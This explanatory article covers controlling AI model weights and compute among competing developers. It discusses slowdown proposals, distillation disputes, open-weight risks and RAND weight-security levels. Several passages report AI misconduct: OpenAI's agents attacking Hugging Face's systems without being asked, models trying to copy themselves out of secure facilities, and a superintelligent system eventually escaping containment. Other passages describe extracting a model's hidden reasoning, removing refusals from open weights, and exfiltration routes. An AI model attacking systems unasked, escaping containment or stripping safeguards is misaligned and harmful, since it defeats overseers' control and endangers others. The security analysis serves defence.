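# Controlling copies of AI model weights and compute among competing developers

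## What would it mean to control the weights and compute of rival AI developers?

Any agreement to slow, share or secure advanced artificial intelligence would have to cover the developing companies' trained models, which are files, and the hardware that trains and runs them. Controlling these assets can mean guarding them, declaring them to a rival or an inspector, counting them, gathering them in known places, or putting them under someone else's authority. Each of these measures works very differently for files than for hardware.

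### Models, weights and chips

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a long chain of arithmetic on text that software has turned into numbers. The result depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights start out random. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and the developer's software measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over trillions of words. In later phases, the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The weights stay fixed after training, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model any number of times to compute replies to requests.

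Training and running a model both need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house, power and cool them. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or a piece of one) in training, and two when the model runs. Training a model with one trillion weights on twenty trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Analysts often count AI chips in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip that performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second in practice. At that rate, the training would take 50,000 H100s about ten weeks. A reply of a thousand tokens needs 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, one sixty-billionth of the training compute. At one byte per weight, the weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive or in the memory of sixteen H100s.

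These are round numbers for illustration, and their proportions matter more than the exact figures. Many current models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers both totals. A shortage of chips is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model or serving millions of customers, but a much smaller one for someone who already has the weights and wants to run a single copy.

### Who holds what

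Frontier companies, the few developers of the most capable models, mostly keep the weights of their best models private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have such closed-weight models. Other developers, including several leading Chinese ones, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and keep. Once people have downloaded the weights, the original developer has little power to control or withdraw the copies, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express.

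Compute has a different set of owners. Nvidia designs a large share of the chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. Cloud hosts such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of the data centres and rent out capacity, so a developer's weights are often stored on machines owned by another company, sometimes a competitor.

States' control comes mainly from their legal power over the weights and compute that others hold. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China but has licensed some, such as Nvidia's H200, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Even under a strict sales ban, firms could still rent access to chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported.

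Suppose two rival developers, Alder and Birch, each have one frontier model. They might be companies in one country or the leading companies of two hostile countries. Alder runs its model in four data centres, one of them rented from a cloud host, and Birch runs its model in three. Even a single model involves many files. Every site that serves customers needs a working copy, and there will also be backups and checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that developers save during training in case something goes wrong.

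Suppose Birch agrees to surrender ten thousand chips and its model to a neutral custodian. By counting the chips it receives, the custodian can confirm that Birch has ten thousand fewer than before and would have to buy or build replacements. The custodian can also load the model and confirm that it is genuine, but cannot tell whether Birch kept another copy. Watching Birch delete a copy would not settle this either, because Birch could have others. This subject invites comparison with programmes of disarmament, demobilisation and reintegration (DDR), in which fighters hand in their rifles after a civil war. Surrendering a chip is like handing in a rifle because the owner no longer has it, whereas a developer that surrenders its weights may still have a copy.

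### Four aims that are easy to confuse

People who speak of "locking down" AI may want any of four things, and a measure that achieves one can leave the others untouched.

Preventing theft is the one aim that requires no agreement between Alder and Birch. Each already wants to stop exfiltration, the removal of its weights without permission, because a thief would get for almost nothing what took the developer months of work on tens of thousands of chips. Better security protects whichever developer is ahead and slows only a rival that was hoping to steal weights.

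Limiting who may use a model controls access. In 2026, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported. That same year, OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access because officials had found similar capabilities in it. Restricting customers doesn't require moving any weights or switching off any chips. It may also leave Alder free to use its own model inside the company, for instance to help build the next one, which is the use that worries many of the people now asking for a slowdown.

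Limits on new training apply to chips and how they are used. An agreement might set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which a training run must be monitored or is prohibited. Alder and Birch would keep all the models they had on the day they signed and could still sell them.

Consolidation, the last of the four aims, means bringing scattered weights or chips into fewer declared places or under fewer holders. Alder and Birch might move their chips to two known sites, or give a third party custody of the weights, which is the power to decide who may store, run, change or delete them. There would be fewer places to guard, but more could be lost if security failed at one of them, and whoever controlled them would have more power. Consolidation is by far the most demanding of the four aims because it requires each developer to give something up, whereas theft prevention only requires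 each to protect its own property.

### The calls for a slowdown, and the refusals

Until 2026 these were mostly questions for specialists. In late July of that year, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes the text and counts 1,224 signatures. It describes the request, which is narrower than some headlines suggested, as a plea to prepare mechanisms for later coordination, with no demand to change the pace now.

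The signatories went to a government because no company can slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared this predicament to the prisoner's dilemma. If Birch slows down and Alder does not, Alder takes the customers and the lead. So each continues whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint slowdown. The comparison may be too pessimistic. Perhaps Alder would keep to a joint slowdown as long as it could see Birch doing the same. The obstacle would then be a lack of information, which inspection could remove. If Alder would cheat even when it could see Birch complying, inspection would have to come with penalties.

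By September the public warnings had become sharper. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then set off most of the argument that followed. Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked to, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

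Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with roughly the access of an employee), that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing progress does not mean halting training. He thought an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it for safety work.

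According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore also called for limits on China's purchases of advanced chips and chipmaking machines, better defences against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. His proposal combines a slowdown for everyone with measures against theft and limits on China's compute.

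Competitors responded warmly and briefly. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said his company would also bring in evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* rightly did not treat as a full endorsement of the plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would limit their use, but Amodei had asked companies to limit development.

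Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself. He also doubted Anthropic's credibility, pointing out that the company was leading that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Neither government that would have to enforce an international slowdown accepted the idea. On 14 September, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry said spreading threat narratives and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. A column in the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as part of a Cold War playbook and said its real purpose was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. China's minister of state security wrote that some countries use the language of national security to deny others advanced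 technology, according to The Insider, a Russian-language outlet relaying the Washington Post.

Trump and the foreign ministry rejected a slowdown on the same day. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reason as "whoever wins AI wins".

China's objection is largely to the framing and chip controls that accompany the proposed limit on training. Zhao told The Indian Express that the foreign ministry had responded to Amodei's framing and had taken no position on any specific mechanism. China's own AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which is non-binding guidance, lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or break out of test environments among the risks. Beijing is unlikely to treat a limit on training as a safety measure while the same proposal would cut off its chips. Nobody in Washington has offered a limit without the chip controls,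 so it is unknown whether Beijing would accept one.

### Agreements from September to December 2026

The two governments did agree to some modest steps. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about incidents. According to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference is only in wording. On 29 September Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms mean the same thing in law for now.

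In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again that month in Shenzhen, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA noted that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. None of this limits weights or compute. The existing limits on compute between the two countries come from American export controls, which Washington imposes without China's consent and tightened in the week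 of the Shenzhen meeting.

More is happening inside the United States, and most of it is voluntary. Also on 29 September, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. In early October, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force soon told AI companies to report incidents, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

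Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one of their representatives, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and instead proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI builds its successors unaided. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but complains that the evaluators the companies have let in lack the employee-like access they were promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

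On 3 December officials met the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set dates. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Although the signatories include Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, none of the dated commitments that CNA lists would have a company declare how many chips it has or where copies of its weights are.

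## How easily do weights spread, and what is a copy worth?

A trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight is a one-terabyte file, or 8 × 10¹² bits. An ordinary data-centre connection, carrying 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) a second, moves the file in 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes. The transfer takes twice as long if developers store weights at two bytes each, and half as long if they compress them to half a byte to run the model more cheaply. Even a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would finish in about 22 hours, and someone could copy the file to a portable drive without using a network.

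### Why ordinary business multiplies copies

A company that sells access to a model can't keep the weights file in one place, though that would make it easier to guard. Alder, the imaginary developer with four data centres, might use 20,000 H100s to serve its customers. If each group of sixteen holds one copy of the weights in memory, there are 1,250 copies. Those copies are lost when the machines lose power, so every site also keeps the file on disk.

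Backups and checkpoints add more copies. A checkpoint every six hours over ten weeks makes 280, and each is several times larger than the finished file because it also holds the running averages that the software needs to resume training. Alder deletes most of them, but the late ones are almost as capable as the finished model. There are also fine-tuned versions, which are trained further on a narrower set of examples. Alder might make one for programmers, one for a bank that wants to run the model on its own machines, and one without safeguards so that its safety researchers can measure what a malicious user could do with the model.

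*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of weight security by RAND, an American policy research organisation. That study covered five settings where copies exist: training, research, use inside the company, service to the public, and installation on a customer's premises. Copies in all five have a legitimate purpose. An agreement that allowed Alder only one copy would end its service, so a workable limit would have to apply to where copies may exist rather than how many there are.

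### What the holder of a copy can do

Thieves who had Alder's file would need sixteen H100s to run the model. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would reduce that to eight, the number in a single standard server. At two FLOP per weight for each token, sixteen H100s could in theory generate about 3,200 tokens a second. The real figure would be lower, because with few users the chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. The output would still be enough for dozens of people, or dozens of software agents working day and night.

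Serving the public takes far more compute. Giving ten million users twenty replies a day each, at a thousand tokens a reply, would take 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day. That would require nearly 12,000 H100s running around the clock, and more at peak hours. The thieves would also need customers willing to buy from them.

Fine-tuning needs an amount of compute much closer to the small end of the range. Training on 100 million tokens, equivalent to several hundred long books, takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A group of 32 H100s could finish in about thirteen hours using a method that trains only a small set of added weights. That much training is enough to adapt the model to a new task or to remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

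A stolen copy helps least with building a successor. Matching Alder's original training run would take 50,000 H100s about ten weeks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that compute for frontier training grows roughly fivefold a year, so a run at next year's frontier would need 250,000 H100s for the same ten weeks. The stolen model could write code and training examples for the new one, and its weights might reveal some of Alder's techniques, but the thieves would still have to obtain the chips.

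### Why an old copy can still be dangerous

The commercial value of a copy falls quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months for language models released between 2012 and 2023. If that trend has continued, a developer could match Alder's model two years later with an eighth of the compute, which 50,000 H100s could supply in nine days. By then customers would have better models to choose from. Competitors can also catch up much sooner. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Fortune (2026) placed near the level of Anthropic's Fable at a lower price.

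An attacker has no such reason to want the newest model. A customer compares a model with others on the market, whereas an attacker only needs one that can defeat the target's defences. For example, all the hackers described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used the more powerful Fable or Mythos. One criminal group began stealing a software company's data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. Another group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic could ban these accounts because the models ran on machines it controlled or were supplied through partners, but it could not have banned someone who had the weights.

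How long a dangerous ability keeps its value depends on the available defences. Hacking ability should become somewhat less valuable as defenders use newer models to find and repair flaws, although many organisations are slow to install the repairs. Software updates can't protect people against a new pathogen, so a model able to help make one might stay dangerous for many years. Retired models therefore give a control agreement an unusual opportunity. Alder would lose little by giving them up because few customers still want them, but their weights may be well worth guarding or deleting.

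### Distillation

A rival can gain much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, so the dispute is only over rivals who do it without permission.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to question its model Claude, which it does not sell in China. OpenAI complained to a congressional committee in the same month that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies, according to Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*. Anthropic's figures have since grown:

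| Claim made | Developer accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not stated | over 150,000 |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | not stated | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not stated | over 13 million |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
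| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding the figures together would count some exchanges twice.

According to Anthropic, the developers reached Claude through proxy services that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. They mainly wanted Claude's reasoning, the working it writes out before an answer, because this teaches a weaker model how to reach answers of its own. Claude normally returns a coded reference instead of the raw reasoning. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. It also alleges that both companies secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies for training. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days.

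Training on such material takes little compute. If each exchange runs to 2,000 tokens, 151 million exchanges contain about 3 × 10¹¹ tokens. Training a trillion-weight model on all of them takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.5 per cent of what Alder used for its original run. But the weaker model must already be fairly capable, and training it to that level takes a large number of chips. Anthropic, which already supported export controls on chips, concludes that distillation strengthens the case for them.

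In September, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, for the state-run Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a common technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. Tian Feng, a former head of research at the industry institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had earlier accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder", according to Chen and Zhang (2026) in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

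Some of the doubts come from outside the Chinese government and industry. In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling to build Kimi K3. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that several researchers responded that evidence was lacking and pointed to the model's own technical innovations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm the charge either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI itself then accused Moonshot on 30 September.

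Anthropic gives fairly detailed evidence that someone extracted Claude's answers on a large scale, including the accounts, the methods and the technical traces it used to identify each company. But the figures come from its own logs, which outsiders cannot check, and the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a rival's model improved. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and showed that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either. If that is right, filtering out dangerous answers would not be enough to stop dangerous abilities from spreading.

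Stopping distillation looks unlikely while the models are on sale. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a grey market that sells access to American models in China at 70 to 90 per cent below official prices. Its customers include students, professors and programmers, and some of the middlemen also sell logs of the conversations to AI developers, who can then use them for distillation without opening an account. Uren thinks the export controls that briefly took Fable offline would probably have stopped distillation, but only because they stopped almost everyone from using the model. Restricting access does seem to help, since Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. Even if Alder's weights were perfectly guarded, competitors could still try to distil it for as long as it answered the public's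 prompts.

### Know-how and independent discovery

Someone who knows how Alder trained its model may not need the model at all. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, whose report came out in July 2026, call this kind of knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They list 44 ways for an outsider to obtain it. Most of these also threaten weights, and six are new:

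- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning from people who have left the company
- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned

The list draws on a workshop and interviews with twenty specialists, who worried most about people. A person can reveal a valuable idea in a sentence, without having to move a terabyte of weights over a cable or on a drive. Participants thought that even the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. These are expert judgements about what is feasible, and the RAND team did not try to estimate the damage from any particular leak.

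Stolen weights let Birch use one model, but a stolen technique could improve every model Birch trains later. If the technique makes training three times as efficient, Birch's 50,000 chips can do the work of 150,000. But Birch needs chips, data and engineers to apply it, so limits on compute restrict the use of stolen techniques more than the small-scale use of stolen weights. DeepSeek is the usual example of know-how making up for limited hardware. Its models of late 2024 and early 2025 matched leading American ones on several tests with perhaps a tenth of the compute. But the often-quoted training cost of 5.6 million dollars covered only the final run, and analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over 500 million dollars.

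Birch might also discover the technique on its own. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks before others discover them, while some might stay unique for years. Observing a product can be enough to show researchers which approach to pursue. Once companies released models that reason at length before answering, competitors knew the approach worked and could look for their own way to do it.

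When Birch's model suddenly improves, Alder cannot tell from the improvement alone whether Birch stole a file, distilled Alder's answers, hired a former employee or had a good idea. An agreement that treated rapid progress as proof of theft would therefore also punish developers who improved their models through honest research.

### Published weights and the open-weight lag

Developers of open-weight models deliberately make them easy to copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. When an update made the closed model GPT-4o flatter its users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were already on other people's machines.

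Whoever holds the weights can also change them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which means altered to stop refusing requests. That figure shows that the alteration is routine, though not how capable the models are or how many people use them. Microsoft and Nvidia, which both support open release, acknowledge in a joint paper that a provider can no longer enforce its safeguards everywhere once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

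More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that wider access helps people find and repair flaws. That month, for example, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack. Open release also lets independent researchers study near-frontier models and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Amodei replied that open weights seemed at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop.

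The companies' argument is more persuasive for hacking than for biological weapons. A defender can use the same model as the attacker to find a flaw and repair it within days, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even with a model's help.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose a middle course in which developers publish a model's weights only after showing that the risks are manageable. Developers can try to make a model safer before release by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. Casper and colleagues describe studies in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological threats, but also a test on gpt-oss that found it ineffective. Filtering may also be poorly suited to reducing hacking risks, because attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge.

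How far open-weight models trail the best closed models is uncertain. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues put the lag at 6 to 12 months, but they took that figure from studies published in 2024 and 2025. An older estimate by the research group Epoch AI, which Özcan and colleagues cite, ranged from 5 to 22 months depending on the task.

Models released since then suggest that the lag is near the short end of the range. Moonshot says Kimi K3 still trails the best American models overall but beats Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. In June, Anthropic warned lawmakers that distillation would help Chinese companies match the hacking ability of its Mythos Preview sooner. Ruberry reported that by the end of September, Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, rivalled Mythos at hacking. Mythos Preview dates from the spring, which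 would put the lag for hacking at about half a year. These claims come from companies with a stake in the matter and cover only particular skills. The lag behind the models that closed developers are testing privately is probably longer.

If the lag is about six months, locking down Alder's newest model would keep its abilities out of general circulation for only about that long. Amodei wanted an extra year or two for safety work, so he would need the developers of open-weight models to wait too. If only closed developers slowed down, the open-weight ones would find it easier to catch up. This effect might be smaller if open-weight developers depend on distilling American models, because they would have fewer new ones to learn from.

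## How can developers stop new copies from being made?

A developer that keeps its weights private decides where copies may exist. To keep that control, it has to stop hackers, spies and its own staff from taking a copy, even though thousands of chips read the weights all day.

### Attackers and security levels

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) wrote after interviewing 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies. The study lists 38 attack vectors, or methods of attack, in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and exploiting software flaws to tampering with suppliers' equipment, blackmailing staff and armed break-ins. Nearly all have worked against real targets, though not necessarily against AI companies.

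RAND sorts attackers into five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"). The specialists estimated how likely a single operation by each class would be to succeed with each method against a technology company with ordinary security. They thought eight of the methods were feasible only for the top two classes, which consist mainly of state operations. A system reaches a security level if it can probably stop attackers of the matching class:

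| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at no one in particular | Multifactor login, access logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, central management of encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Few storage places, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people |
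| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete isolation from outside networks, supervised access for everyone |

Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND also recommends independent layers of defence, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces another.

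The levels are expert judgements, and the experts agreed much more about the bottom of the scale than the top. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Strength in one area also doesn't make up for weakness in another, so excellent encryption won't help Alder if a researcher has an unencrypted checkpoint on a laptop.

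### Standards for SL3 and SL5

RAND offered its 2024 lists as information for security teams, and two later documents turn the levels into something closer to a checklist. Both adapt the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's long-established catalogue of security controls, which many companies already use.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) proposes 262 controls against organised criminals and insiders. They address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. A developer could introduce the controls step by step within six to twelve months, which would fit into the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain for safety work. But if Alder and Birch were the leading companies of two hostile countries, each would mainly fear the other's intelligence services, which SL3 is not designed to stop.

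The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, drafted in March 2026 and updated in June, aims to stop new copies from being made. It is designed for an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to a billion dollars and techniques well ahead of anything publicly known. It has only 43 controls because it concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. For most other measures, it will rely on existing government standards. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies.

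The task force's goal is that by 2028 or 2029, a developer could adopt Security Level 5 (SL5) within six months of deciding to. That may be too late for SL5's main purpose, which is to protect companies whose models can do most of their AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the present path, models will probably be able to do that before anyone reaches SL5.

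### Fewer storage places

RAND recommends centralising the weights as early as SL2, because a security team cannot monitor copies it does not know about. In May 2025, Thiergart said in a conference talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still had weights on their own laptops.

Alder would still need its 1,250 working copies in chip memory. But it could keep one file on disk at each of its four data centres, put a few backups in guarded storage and delete the checkpoints it no longer needs.

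A developer could also stop most of its employees from accessing the weights file directly. Researchers can still test the model by sending it prompts and fine-tune it by submitting training jobs. From SL3 upwards, RAND recommends that staff work through interfaces of this kind, with as little code as possible between them and the weights, because every extra program might contain a flaw.

### Encryption in storage and in use

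Encryption makes a stolen file useless unless the thief also has the key. This works well for files on disk or in transit between data centres. Protecting the weights is harder while the model is running, because chips cannot calculate with encrypted weights at any useful speed and must decrypt them first.

Confidential computing is meant to confine decryption to the chip. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip blocks the host computer from its protected memory before decrypting them there. It encrypts its results before the host can read them. The chip can also sign a statement identifying itself and the software it is running, and the owner can check this statement before sending any weights. This would be especially useful to Alder in the data centre it rents, where a competitor's engineers may fully control the host machines.

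RAND's specialists agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that confidential computing was the right next step, although it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps two years later. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depend on the host's processor for part of the protection, and chip companies do not claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware. New security features take years to design, so developers have to request them from chip companies long before they need them.

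### Approval by several people

A single dishonest or blackmailed employee should not be able to release the weights. The SL5 draft therefore requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations, at least one of them with the highest clearance. A developer can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key into parts that are useless on their own.

The same technique might be useful in an agreement. If an outside custodian held one part of the key, Alder could not decrypt its own weights without the custodian's consent. But this would work only if Alder had never had an unprotected copy, and proving that is much harder.

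RAND's specialists disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought a limit that low was unnecessary or unworkable. Safer interfaces make the disagreement less important because they let many people use a model without being able to copy it.

### Vetted staff

Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of clearance. The lowest requires basic background checks, and the highest requires interviews with the employee and references, close monitoring at work and restrictions after the person leaves. Only people with the highest clearance could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they could not enter alone.

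The group doubts that a private company can vet people well enough to keep out a determined state's agents. Governments have more information and stronger legal powers, but Thiergart said in her talk that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that a very large share of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens. State privacy laws, such as California's, may also limit how closely employers can monitor their staff.

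Vetting also helps protect the algorithmic know-how that trusted employees carry, which RAND considers far harder to contain than weights. A limit on large file transfers would not have stopped the Google engineer Thiergart mentioned, who left the company with more than 500 documents about chip design.

### Isolated facilities

At SL5, the whole network where people develop and use the model has no connection to the outside world. It contains smaller networks, called "weight enclaves", that hold the weights and the chips that run them. Each enclave occupies a single building or site. Guards and double doors control the entrances, shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from escaping, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

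Only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. Researchers cannot write and run code there interactively, the way they normally do elsewhere. They try out most of their ideas on the wider isolated network, which has looser rules but no direct access to the weights.

These walls should also obstruct a model that tries to copy itself out, which Thiergart regards as a new kind of insider threat. But the March draft has no measures specifically for that case, and it predates the summer attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Thiergart does not expect any containment to hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, though she thinks it could delay its escape.

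### A limit on outgoing data

Weights are much larger than most of what a developer needs to send out of an enclave, so a physical limit on the speed of the outgoing connection can make them slow to copy out while still letting most other traffic through. The limit works even if an intruder already controls the computers inside.

Suppose Alder limits the connection to 1 megabit (10⁶ bits) a second. The one-terabyte file would then take

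8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits a second = 8 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 93 days.

On the ordinary 10-gigabit connection it would take 13 minutes. A thief would also need the entire connection for those three months, leaving nothing for legitimate traffic and giving Alder plenty of time to notice.

The limit protects less if the file is smaller. At half a byte per weight, the transfer would take 46 days. The larger file would also take 46 days if two enclaves held the same model and each had its own 1-megabit connection, since a thief could take half from each. Alder should therefore set one combined limit for all the sites that hold a model, which is another reason to have few of them. A network limit also doesn't stop anyone from carrying out a drive, so Alder still needs the guards, searches and two-person rules.

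Thiergart and colleagues do not specify a speed limit. They say it should depend on the size of the model and the attackers a developer expects. RAND's specialists argued heatedly about whether such limits make sense. Some thought them extremely useful and almost painless, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

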